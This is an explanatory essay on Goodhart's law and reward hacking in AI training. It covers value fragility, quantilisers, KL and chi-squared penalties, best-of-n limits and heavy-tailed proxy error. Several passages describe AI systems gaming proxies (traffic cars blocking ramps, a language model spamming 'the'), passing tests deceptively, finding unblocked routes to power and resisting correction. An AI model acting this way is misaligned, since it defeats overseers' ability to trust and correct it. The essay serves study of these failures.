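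Carlsmith tests the fragility argument by applying it to people, since nothing in it is specific to AI. If small differences in values are disastrous under extreme optimisation, one person's ideal future should be close to worthless to another. Some of his friends would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or one spent in machines that simulate good experiences. Yudkowsky treats both as ways to lose everything of value. Classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. Under extreme optimisation, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

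Carlsmith considers the reply that people would agree after enough reflection to be a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He still expects that many people, given such power, would produce a future far better than a worthless one. If he is right, the fragility argument is too strong, and whatever limits the damage from differences between people might also limit the damage from some AI systems' errors. But people have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, and the comparison doesn't establish that a trained network's errors are as mild as the differences between two people.

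### Learned concepts as targets and as filters

Grace has also argued that neural networks learn human faces well without an exact definition of a face. Faces look fragile in much the same way as values, because a picture of a face with no nose is bad even if everything else is right. Yet networks trained on examples don't usually leave out the nose. Learning from many examples seems to capture details that a person writing a definition might forget.

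However, producing a typical face is a much weaker test than producing the image that scores highest as a face. A network that imitates its training examples stays close to them, while a search for the highest score can reach any possible image. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith similarly suspects that classifying unfamiliar cat pictures correctly requires a less accurate concept of a cat than creating the most cat-like image possible. Image models asked for a maximally cat-like picture give quite reasonable answers, but he leans towards a harder test, in which researchers use a classifier's gradients to search for the image it scores highest. He adds that no one knows what a similar search would find in people.

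The essay replies to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term goals would produce a roughly worthless world. Carlsmith argues that instead of such optimisers, developers should build systems that follow instructions and refuse to seize power, and he thinks the concepts behind a refusal can be less exact.

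Carlsmith imagines two AIs. The first is safe partly because it cares about honesty, which stops it from lying even when a lie would gain it power. The second cares about "schmonesty", a concept that agrees with honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation it meets, and in a way that permits a catastrophe. Two people can likewise disagree about honesty in strange hypothetical cases and still both be trustworthy in an unusual real one. Carlsmith grants that the unfamiliar concept makes the AI's behaviour harder to predict.

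This argument relies on using the concept as a filter. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available. The concept therefore faces less direct optimisation, but it still faces some because the search for a good action continues among everything that passes the filter. Suppose an AI compares a million plans for making money, of which 1,000 involve deceit, and its filter catches 999 of those. If deceitful plans are the most profitable, the AI will choose the one that the filter missed.

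Carlsmith treats a version of this, which he calls "nearest unblocked neighbor", as one of the two biggest problems for his approach. He points out that a more exact concept wouldn't remove it, because an AI with a perfectly human idea of honesty could still find a way to take power without lying. His proposed remedies include restricting the AI's options and giving its refusals enough weight against its other aims. So approximate concepts are more plausible as filters than as targets, but only if the search behind the filter isn't too strong or has few dangerous options to find.

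Carlsmith draws his evidence that the concepts generalise from language models. These models learn what helpfulness and honesty mean from human text early in training, so later training can draw on those concepts. Evolution, to which Wentworth had compared training, couldn't have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because people had no such concept until recently. Researchers who look inside the models often find recognisable representations, although Carlsmith warns that they may notice and report mainly those. He also argues that models trained to behave well have continued to do so in a fair range of new situations. Anyone who counts strange failures as evidence that alignment is hard should also count the cases where good behaviour carried over.

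The image classifiers in Carlsmith's comparison can be reliable enough for ordinary use on pictures unlike those in training, but small, deliberate changes to a picture can fool them in ways that would never fool a person. An AI that might cause a catastrophe, he says, has to be radically more reliable. The comparison also doesn't cover an AI that behaves well in tests to mislead its developers. And a model can understand honesty perfectly without being motivated by it. Carlsmith thinks that relying on AIs smarter than people, with strange motives, to refuse power would be extremely dangerous, but he doesn't think the strangeness alone makes failure nearly certain.

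### Whether human values have an exact definition

The 2ε bound assumes that V has a definite value for every outcome. Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, questioned this in the comments under Wentworth's post. He argued that human values, and any pointer towards them, are messy and contingent. He regards some of his intuitions as his real values and others as biases, but the way he separates them is thoroughly messy too. He thinks researchers look for the wrong kind of solution when they assume that people must find their True Values before Goodhart's law amplifies every difference from them.

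Wentworth replied that values look messy only because nobody has yet found the right way to describe them. He returned to the example of the value of nails. The competitive markets and reputation systems that point to that value now have clean mathematical descriptions, but he expects that most people before the mid-twentieth century would have thought markets inherently messy too. He had made the same mistake as a student of systems biology, when he argued with his adviser that living things were too messy for some of their research goals.

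Steiner answered that a nail factory's revenue is a good guide to the quality of its nails only within a small region around the present world, and would fail if factory owners became too clever or technology changed too much. Wentworth replied that this missed his point. He had claimed that a competitive market combined with reputation points to a nail's value, and that the mathematics of efficient markets specifies when this pointer breaks down. He had not claimed that revenue itself is a robust measure of that value. Knowing when the pointer breaks down is an advantage over using a learned proxy, which usually leaves the region where it is accurate without any warning. But this knowledge doesn't make the pointer work under more conditions, and a powerful optimiser may well create conditions where it fails.

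Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, raised a different difficulty. His genes and about 38 years of experience have given him preferences that are partly inconsistent, easy to manipulate and unreliable in unfamiliar circumstances. Scientists might one day write down the learning process that produced them, though not the vast amount of experience it learned from. Even then, somebody would have to decide what an AI should do when his preferences conflict. The AI could ask Byrnes, but he might not know, or might give an answer he would later regret. If it aimed instead for whatever he would approve of in hindsight, it could succeed by brainwashing him. Byrnes considers this a question about what ought to happen, and suspects, with low confidence, that any good answer will itself be fairly messy.

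Wentworth's biology example doesn't answer this objection, because a clean description of how preferences form wouldn't settle which preferences an AI should follow. He says it would count against his view if many capable people with strong incentives looked for a clean definition and failed. But he also says the skill this takes is rare, so the lack of a definition so far is weak evidence either way.

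If Byrnes is right, learned concepts have one advantage over formal definitions, because a network can store a great deal of untidy detail. But the same untidiness weakens the case for relying on generalisation. Where people's preferences are undefined or conflicting, there is no definite target for U to approximate. A small uniform error could then be defined only over the outcomes that people are able to judge, not over all possible outcomes.

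Another commenter rejected the choice between alignment by default and a search for True Names, arguing that the robustness a proxy needs depends on how strongly, how early and how sharply training pushes AI systems to resist correction as they become more capable. The size of this pressure is unknown. If it is zero, ordinary training is enough. If it is moderate, developers need better methods for keeping systems correctable and for detecting bad behaviour. They would need the exact foundations that Wentworth is looking for only if the pressure were effectively infinite.

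A reply to TLW in the same discussion also argues that the radio example involves an adversary who looks for every leak, whereas alignment aims to build a system that helps keep the plan on course. A flaw that would be fatal against an eavesdropper might never matter in a system that isn't looking for it. But an ordinary search can still find such a flaw by accident, as the railway example shows, so a less accurate proxy is enough for a system built to help only if the system also detects when a high score looks wrong.

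## The case for limiting the search instead of perfecting the proxy

Developers could also accept a proxy's errors and limit how hard the system searches for high scores. In the railway example with 20 switches, a search that compares 100 random settings will almost never find the one that crashes the trains.

### How selection multiplies error

Let p(y) be the probability of an outcome y under the base distribution, and π(y) its probability after optimisation. Suppose optimisation makes no outcome more than C times as likely as before, so that π(y) ≤ C·p(y) for every y. The average size of the error after optimisation then has a ceiling:

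Σ π(y)|X(y)| ≤ C · Σ p(y)|X(y)|.

The sum on the right is the average error under the base distribution. Developers can estimate it from ordinary samples if they can judge V on them. Capping C therefore lets them use a measurement made before optimisation to guarantee something about the result.

For best-of-n, C is n, because an outcome can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n·p(y). With an average error of 0.001, the ceiling is 0.1 at n = 100 and 1,000 at n = 1,000,000. The second ceiling is useless if V runs from 0 to 100. Doubling n adds one bit of selection and doubles the ceiling, so each added bit halves the average error developers can tolerate.

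By the same reasoning, V must rise by at least the gain in U minus (C + 1) times the average error. If best-of-100 raises the average U by 0.5 in this example, V rises by at least 0.399.

The ceiling is a worst case. Suppose the million options in the earlier example are equally likely. If every option has an error of 0.001, the average error stays at 0.001 for every n. If instead the highest-scoring option has an error of 1,000 and the rest have none, best-of-100 picks that option about once in 10,000 runs, for an average error of about 0.1, the most the ceiling allows. With a million draws, the search picks it about 63 per cent of the time, and the average error is about 632. The ceiling also limits only the average error, so it gives little protection where a single bad outcome would be irreversible.

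Limiting the search may sacrifice little value, because the benefits often grow slowly as the search gets stronger. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) shows that if V is normally distributed, even a perfect selector choosing among n candidates gains at most √(2 log n) standard deviations on average. Its expected gain is about 2.5 standard deviations at n = 100 and 4.9 at n = 1,000,000. This ten-thousandfold increase in candidates less than doubles the possible gain, but it raises the upper bound on error ten-thousandfold. A stronger search would be more attractive if V were heavy-tailed, with rare and enormous successes.

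### Quantilisers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed an agent called a quantiliser around this kind of limit. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, it ranks actions by U and chooses at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution, such as actions weighted by how likely a person is to take them. Each action in that top fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so C is 1/q. Taylor proved that choosing from the top tenth causes at most ten times the expected harm of following the base distribution, and choosing from the top hundredth at most a hundred times. This holds for any harm that U fails to count, provided the harm is never negative.

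Taylor's example is an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, with no penalty for causing a crash. Suppose one human trading strategy in a million causes a crash, and those strategies are the most profitable. A maximiser will cause a crash, while a quantiliser with q = 0.01 will do so at most once in 10,000 choices.

A quantiliser achieves the highest average U possible for a given cap on C because, as *when to use quantilization* explains, it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows and all others none. Best-of-n has the same cap but only approaches it for outcomes at the very top. The winner of best-of-100 lands on average at the 99.0th percentile of U, compared with the 99.5th for a quantiliser with q = 0.01.

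This difference rarely matters in practice, and *explained simply quantilizers* describes best-of-n as simpler than a quantiliser and almost as good. The post treats Taylor's optimality theorem as more important than the general idea of staying close to a safe policy, which language-model training already uses. Under this theorem, developers can't do better than a quantiliser if they know only that the base distribution has a limited expected cost. If they also know which actions are dangerous, they could exclude those actions directly.

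An AI that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the work. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will usually avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. The probability that a quantiliser delegates to a maximiser is at most 1/q times the probability under the base distribution.

### Limiting the average ratio

The cap C depends on the single outcome whose probability rises most. A less restrictive approach uses A, the average of π(y)/p(y) over the optimised system's outputs. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

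average |X| after optimisation ≤ √(A × average X² before optimisation).

The chi-squared divergence is A − 1. For best-of-n, A equals n²/(2n − 1), or about n/2, so this ceiling grows with the square root of n. If the root-mean-square error is 0.001, the ceiling is 0.007 at n = 100 and 0.71 at n = 1,000,000. But root-mean-square error gives large errors extra weight, so the single error of 1,000 among a million options has a root-mean-square of 1. The ceiling at n = 100 is then about 7, much looser than the 0.1 from the previous method.

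KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between each outcome's new and old probabilities. If an outcome becomes a million times as likely, that logarithm is only about 14, so a KL penalty discourages such changes much less than a penalty on the ratio itself would. It can fail altogether when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

*Correlated Proxies* therefore recommends a chi-squared penalty. The paper requires U to correlate with V only on the states and actions that a base policy encounters, and allows errors of any size elsewhere. It defines reward hacking as the optimised policy doing worse than the base policy, so avoiding reward hacking is a weaker standard than survival.

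One of its experiments simulates traffic with a few autonomous cars among human drivers. V is the negative of total commuting time, and U is average speed. Maximising U led the autonomous cars to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway moving while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers rarely do this, so a penalty for departing from normal driving discourages it.

The penalty applies to a policy's occupancy, which is how often it reaches each state and takes each action there, and not just to its choice of actions in a given state. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the base policy's actions but took glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The table gives the median V over five training runs, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose values are in thousands.

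| Environment | Base policy | U without a penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on V itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

The chi-squared penalty prevented a collapse in all three environments. It also achieved about 85 per cent of the improvement from training on V in traffic and glucose, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulation. These results use the best penalty strength for each method, which developers couldn't identify without measuring V. In a test with a language model, where a larger reward model served as V, having a penalty mattered far more than which one was used. The chi-squared penalty reached 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, compared with 16.37 for the base model and 9.16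 after optimisation without a penalty.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train a policy to do as well as possible under the least favourable V that still has correlation r with U. If U and V are both scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, then

gain in V ≥ r·g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²),

where g is the gain in U and χ² is the chi-squared divergence. The first term is the part of V that moves with U. The second is the most that the rest of V could lose. The table applies the formula to best-of-n with normally distributed scores and a correlation of 0.8. Its last column assumes that U and V are jointly normal.

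| n | Gain in U | Guaranteed gain in V | Gain in V if jointly normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.40 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.05 | 1.49 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −1.93 | 2.01 |

A correlation of 0.8 doesn't guarantee any improvement once n exceeds about 21, though V keeps rising as n grows if U and V are jointly normal. Developers can't tell from the correlation alone whether V will keep rising. Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case results than the earlier chi-squared method across five environments. Their guarantee doesn't cover outcomes that the base policy never produces, where V could be arbitrarily bad.

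### Choosing how far to search

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much best-of-n can lose compared with a good alternative policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss is at most about

A/n + ε√n,

where ε is the root-mean-square error and A is now the average ratio for the alternative policy. A larger n makes it more likely that a good answer is among the candidates, which shrinks the first term, but it also gives the search more chances to find an error. If A is about 1 and ε is 0.001, both terms are 0.01 at n = 100. Huang and colleagues prove that in the worst case best-of-n can't do much better than this for any n, while another method can reduce the loss to about 0.001.

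Inference-time pessimism sets a threshold for the proxy U and accepts candidates with a probability proportional to how far they exceed it. A separate setting controls caution and caps the density ratio. Once there are enough candidates to run the procedure, drawing more doesn't make the selection stricter. The true value V can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level, so the proxy may not survive in the strict sense, but the guarantee doesn't weaken as the number of candidates grows.

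Huang and colleagues tested best-of-n and the cautious method on school mathematics problems, with 8,192 candidate answers per question from a small language model. The cautious method had its largest advantage over best-of-n when the proxy was poor. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-n lowered accuracy by 5.6 per cent from the model's ordinary level, while the cautious method raised it by 0.9 per cent. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1 per cent and the cautious method by 12.4 per cent. Many of the differences in the wider experiments weren't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because answers were simply right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n does nearly as well as possible.

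*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends best-of-n on different grounds. Best-of-n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor when methods are judged by how often their answers beat an alternative's. But this measure ignores the size of each win or loss, so a disastrous answer counts the same as a slightly worse one. The result may explain best-of-n's popularity, but it's less reassuring where a single answer could do great harm.

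Even a very weak search can do harm when the proxy is wrong about only one output in twenty. Suppose the search samples n outputs and keeps the one that scores highest on the proxy, U. Suppose also that an output's true value, V, equals its percentile on U, as a fraction from 0 to 1, except that the top 5 per cent of outputs are worthless. The average V of the chosen output is 0.45 at n = 1 and peaks at 0.62 at n = 4, which is the best place to stop. It falls below its starting value at n = 14 and is only 0.07 at n = 50.

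*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that, for any bounded, non-negative V, average V under best-of-n either moves in one direction or turns exactly once as n grows. This is too broad. Suppose V is 1 for outputs between the 65th and 75th percentiles of U or between the 99th and 99.5th, and 0 elsewhere. Average V then falls from 0.16 at n = 3 to 0.08 at n = 15, rises to 0.25 at n = 140 and falls below 0.01 by n = 1,000. The claim holds if V rises with the percentile and then falls, as in the previous example, but developers would have to know that V has this shape before relying on it.

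Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates where the peak lies from a set of outputs scored on both U and V. It can also tune a softer version of best-of-n that picks a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. In one test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between U and V for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses. From about n = 50, the softer method scored roughly 10 per cent higher on V than ordinary best-of-n. In practice, they suggest using a language model as a judge, or a more expensive reward model, to supply V for a one-time calibration, so the limit on the search would depend on the accuracy of a second proxy.

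### Agents that do not search for high grades

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues that an agent does not need to search for high scores. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural". By robust grading he means a proxy that stays accurate even when an AI searches for plans that score well on it.

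Turner considers an agent that cares only about how many diamonds an extremely smart person thinks a plan will produce. A plan that fools the person is as good to this agent as one that works, so the agent has a reason to look for errors in the person's judgement. An agent that values diamonds themselves has a reason to avoid such errors. It may misjudge a plan, but it gains nothing by seeking out plans that merely look good to it. Similarly, a doctor who wants her patients to recover doesn't search through every imaginable treatment for the one that would impress her most.

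If Turner is right, an agent's values need to work only in the situations it enters, not across all possible plans. The agent can also help protect those values. For example, a person who knows he makes bad decisions when tired can put off a decision until morning without first learning to decide well at any hour.

Critics reply that any useful AI must somehow select strongly among plans, and developers still need a reason to expect that selection to favour good outcomes. If training produces an agent that values something slightly different from diamonds, the agent will compete with people for resources to get it and won't regard the difference as a mistake. Another objection is that Turner's argument works only against simple, fixed graders facing an enormous range of plans. A grader that combines many separate judgements and that people keep updating might tolerate errors just as well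 if it had only a few plans to assess.

Turner seems right that an exhaustive search for high grades is a design choice. His argument gives less reason to expect that training will produce the intended values. Even an agent that truly wants diamonds may run a very wide search for part of its work, such as by having a program test millions of mine designs, and errors in that program's scoring would then matter as they do in any other wide search.

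### Where limits stop working

A series of limited choices can add up to strong optimisation. Suppose a harmful plan takes six steps, each with a 1 per cent chance under the base distribution and each in the top tenth by U. The base distribution completes the plan once in a trillion attempts. A quantiliser that chooses each step separately from the top tenth makes every step ten times as likely, so it completes the plan once in a million attempts. If each step instead caused harm independently, the total expected harm would be at most ten times as great. The danger therefore comes from harms that require several steps together, and Taylor found that ordinary quantilisers behave poorly in repeated games. Choosing among whole plans makes any plan at most ten times as likely, but only by making the selection much weaker overall.

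The problem also arises in training if each round uses the previous round's system as its base. Three rounds with a cap of 100 each could make some behaviour a million times as likely as at the start. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement in V over long tasks.

A limit on one method may also leave another unrestricted. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of exploiting a scoring error: changing a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising a prompt it keeps using. In a small worked example, the behaviour each method favours depends on where the error is. A cap on the number of candidates per answer would not stop errors from accumulating in a prompt the system keeps rewriting.

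The base distribution may be unsafe. If one in a thousand of its outputs is harmful, a cap of 100 allows up to one in ten after optimisation. It may also produce good outputs too rarely. If only one in a billion of its plans would cure a certain disease, an AI that reliably finds such a plan has to make these plans about a billion times as likely. The average error would then have to be below one in a billion to keep the ceiling on error below 1. For tasks that ordinary behaviour almost never accomplishes, limiting the search therefore either prevents success or requires an almost exact proxy.

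Developers can ease this problem by checking the proxy on the kinds of outputs the optimised system is likely to produce. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proposes collecting true scores on samples from a distribution that covers the range between the system trained on U and the one that training on V would have produced. It proves that the resulting loss depends on how accurate the corrected proxy is on those samples and how well they cover that range. But this method requires reliable judgements of V on unusual outputs, which are often the hardest to judge.

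Developers also have reasons to loosen a limit. In the mathematics experiments, the cautious method scored slightly lower than best-of-n with the best reward model, so a company competing on benchmark results would have seen caution as a disadvantage. The method does not prevent the company from reducing the caution setting, and a rival may do so first. The right limit is also hard to identify because, as Huang and colleagues point out, developers may be unable to tell where overoptimisation begins, especially for an individual prompt.

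## Regressional error: when noise in the proxy is survivable

How tightly developers need to limit a search depends on the kind of error in the proxy. The mildest kind is noise unrelated to the goal. Suppose the goal V and the noise X are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. What is the average V among outcomes with score u?

To find out, split V into a part proportional to the score and a remainder, V = kU + R, and choose k so that R has zero covariance with U. Because X is independent of V, the covariance of V with U is just Var(V), and the variance of U is Var(V) + Var(X). This makes k the ratio of the two. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance implies independence, so R still averages zero whatever the score. Therefore

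E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If V and the error each have a variance of 1, then on average half of any score is V and half is error. The highest of 1,000 normal draws is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. U has a standard deviation of √2, so the highest-scoring of 1,000 samples has an average score of 4.58 and an average V of 2.29.

| Candidates (n) | V with a perfect proxy | Winner's U with the noisy proxy | Winner's V with the noisy proxy |
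|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 100,000 | 4.38 | 6.20 | 3.10 |
| 10,000,000 | 5.30 | 7.50 | 3.75 |

The noisy proxy yields 0.71 times as much V as a perfect one at every n, where 0.71 is the correlation between U and V. Since this ratio is constant, V never falls as n grows, and the proxy survives any strength of optimisation. The loss can still be large, because the noisy proxy needs about 250,000 candidates to reach the V that a perfect proxy reaches with 1,000.

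The winner's score also increasingly overstates its V as n grows, although the error averages zero across all candidates. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. It is a reason to expect the winner's V to be lower than its score, but not to choose a different candidate. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the correlation between U and V among the top-scoring outcomes falls towards zero in this model, though extremely slowly. V still keeps rising, so this is the benign grade of Goodhart's law.

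### Heavier tails

The constant discount depends on how quickly extreme errors become rare. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains this by considering how an outcome could get a very high score, such as a U of 10. If V and X are both standard normal, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a V of 0 with an error of 10. Extreme values of either part are so improbable that high scores nearly always come from a mix of both, so searching for high U also raises V.

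Suppose instead that V and X both follow a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails. Putting the whole 10 into one part is then about six times as likely as the even split. A very high score usually comes from one extreme value, which is equally likely to be V or X if the two have the same tails, but is almost always X if X has the heavier tail by a wide enough margin.

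*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) states this as two theorems. In both, V and X are independent, and optimisation again means raising a threshold t on U.

- V grows without limit if it has a finite mean and no upper bound, and if the chance that X exceeds t + 1, divided by the chance that it exceeds t, tends to zero. Normal error meets this condition, and so does any error with an upper bound.
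- V returns to its starting average if X is subexponential, a slightly stronger condition than being heavy-tailed, and V's tail is thinner than X's by more than a factor of t. They call this result catastrophic Goodhart.

In the second theorem, the tail of X is so flat that the chance of passing the threshold hardly depends on V. An outcome with a V of 0 needs an error of 1,000 to score 1,000, and an outcome with a V of 3 needs 997. If errors of 997 are barely more common than errors of 1,000, the two outcomes are almost equally likely to be selected.

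Exponential tails fall between these cases. If V is standard normal and the error follows a Laplace distribution (exponential tails on both sides) with the same variance, V levels off at 1.41. El-Mhamdi and Hoang analyse a similar case in which V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. If the error averages 0.1, V rises to 0.90 and stays there. The proxy survives, but searching harder after V levels off doesn't improve it.

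Independent error can't make selection worse on average than no selection, though a heavy tail may erase everything a weaker search gained. An outcome with true value v passes the threshold t when its error X is at least t − v. X has the same distribution for every v, so the chance of passing never falls as v rises. Selection therefore keeps at least as large a share of good outcomes as of bad ones, and the average V can't drop below its starting level. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, since a higher V never reduces a candidate's chance of winning.

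Kwa and colleagues checked these predictions by simulating best-of-n for n up to 65,536. The standard deviation was 2 for V and, in all but one case, 1 for the error. With normally distributed error, V rose throughout. In five of six combinations with lognormal or t-distributed error, V peaked at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000 and then declined. In the sixth, it kept rising until close to the end of the range. With error from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, V never rose noticeably.

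### How soon the decline begins

These theorems concern the limit, and a real search may stop long before it. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao et al., 2026) estimates how fast V returns to its starting level when V is bounded and the error has a t distribution with ν degrees of freedom. The remaining gain shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/ν). At n = 512, this factor is about 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. In the paper's simulations, V declined within 512 candidates for every ν up to 6 but was still rising at 512 for ν = 30. A t-distributed error is heavy-tailed by definition, but at ν = 30 it behaves like normal noise in any search of ordinary size.

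El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest a limit on how selective one can safely be. When V is bounded and the error follows a power law, they warn against keeping a smaller fraction of outcomes than √(1/ρ² − 1), where ρ is the correlation between U and V before selection. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is the top 48 per cent, which is very little selection. At 0.99 it is the top 14 per cent, and keeping only the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995.

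This rule seems too strict as general advice. In another of their examples, V also follows a power law, with a somewhat thinner tail than the error. Following the rule would mean stopping at the top 1 in 256, but the harmful effect only appears at about 1 in 4 million. With normal noise, no stopping point is needed. Correlation measures the typical size of the error, but the damage here comes from extreme errors.

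V may also change direction more than once. When V is uniform and the error is lognormal, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggest that V rises, falls and then rises to a new high, though they warn that the numerics may be unreliable. If the second rise is real, it can't last, because lognormal error meets the conditions of the second theorem, so V must eventually return to its starting average.

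### Why a KL penalty can fail

Developers often train a language model to maximise the proxy score U minus β times the model's KL divergence from the base model, hoping that a model close to the base can't exploit the proxy's errors much. Kwa and colleagues prove that staying close doesn't ensure this when the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, because some policy can then reach an arbitrarily high average U within any KL limit above zero.

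The construction moves a small amount of probability to outcomes with very large errors. For example, if the chance that X exceeds t is 1/t³ for t above 1, the construction makes the model produce outcomes with X above t more often.

| Errors above | Their new share of outputs | Rise in average U | KL in nats | Times likelier than before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 10 million |
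| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15 | 0.0003 | 10 trillion |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,500 | 0.034 | 1,000 trillion |

With heavy tails, the logarithm in the KL divergence grows more slowly than the size of the error, so rarer and larger errors produce the same gain with ever less KL divergence. With standard normal error, raising the average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112.5 nats. A cap on the probability ratio, as in a quantiliser, would rule out every row of the table.

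In the last row, 999 outputs in 1,000 are distributed almost exactly as before, so the average V can barely change if V is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also prove that when V is light-tailed, its average must approach that of the base model as the KL divergence goes to zero. A model can therefore have an enormous average U and a tiny KL divergence while being no better than the base model.

Light-tailed independent error is much less dangerous. The optimal policy under the penalty multiplies each outcome's probability by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β) times e^(X/β). Because the error X is independent of V, the policy at a given β raises V exactly as much as it would if the proxy had no error. Kwa and colleagues conclude that V grows without limit as β goes to zero. They state this for all light-tailed errors, but the result requires tails thinner than exponential.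 With Laplace error of scale b, no optimal policy exists when β is b or less.

The proof shows that bad policies with high scores exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues say that under an ordinary penalty, the reward and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may let V grow as well. They are more worried about methods that hold KL near a fixed target. Once the average score is very large, a system trained this way gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary answers.

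To see whether training could end up there, they fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model with a KL target of 0.5. A reward model stood in for V, and they added an artificial heavy-tailed error that depended on how often the word "the" appeared. Halfway through, the model wrote reasonable text with too many instances of "the". By the end, it was repeating the word over and over, and U exceeded a billion. They point out that capping the reward would have prevented this, but that a cap causes problems when V itself is heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

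### A rare error that correlation does not reveal

An error doesn't need a heavy tail in the mathematical sense to cause a decline. In the normal model with both variances at 1, suppose that one output in 10,000, regardless of its quality, triggers a fault that adds 10 to its score. The correlation between U and V falls only from 0.707 to 0.705, and a tester who checks 1,000 random outputs has a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault.

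| Candidates (n) | Chance that at least one has the fault | Winner's V | Winner's V without the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.08 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.13 | 2.72 |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.65 | 2.91 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 1.06 | 3.10 |
| 10,000,000 | over 99.9% | 2.29 | 3.75 |

The selected output's V peaks at about 1,000 candidates. Beyond that, the sample is increasingly likely to include a faulty output, which nearly always wins. If there is only one, its V averages zero, like that of any random output. By 10 million candidates there are about a thousand faulty outputs. They all have the same 10 extra points, so the search selects among them on V and ordinary noise, and the result matches best-of-1,000 without the fault.

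The recovery depends on the fault always adding the same amount. If its size varied with a heavy tail, the search would keep finding larger faults instead of better outputs. The recovery also comes too late to help most searches, because V stays below its value at n = 1,000 until n is in the millions. Kwa and colleagues' first theorem applies because the error as a whole is still light-tailed. The theorem correctly predicts that V eventually grows without limit, but it doesn't show that V dips first.

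Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this problem. If two proxies differ only in the top fraction δ of their scores, best-of-n can't distinguish them until n is near 1/δ. A test on 1,000 candidates per prompt therefore gives no assurance about best-of-100,000, even if V rises steadily throughout the test.

### What reward models' scores show

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also had Llama 2 7B-chat write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, which they scored with Starling. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's on the Llama text looked approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

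Random sampling rarely reaches the extremes, so the researchers also used an algorithm that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best sequence scored only about 2.6 points above Llama's average, and Llama was very unlikely to write it, with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that produced this sequence 1 per cent of the time would raise its average score by 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama. By the standard formula, best-of-n reaches the same KL when it chooses among about 1.7 million candidates. The search found no sign of the enormous errors at low KL that catastrophic Goodhart requires.

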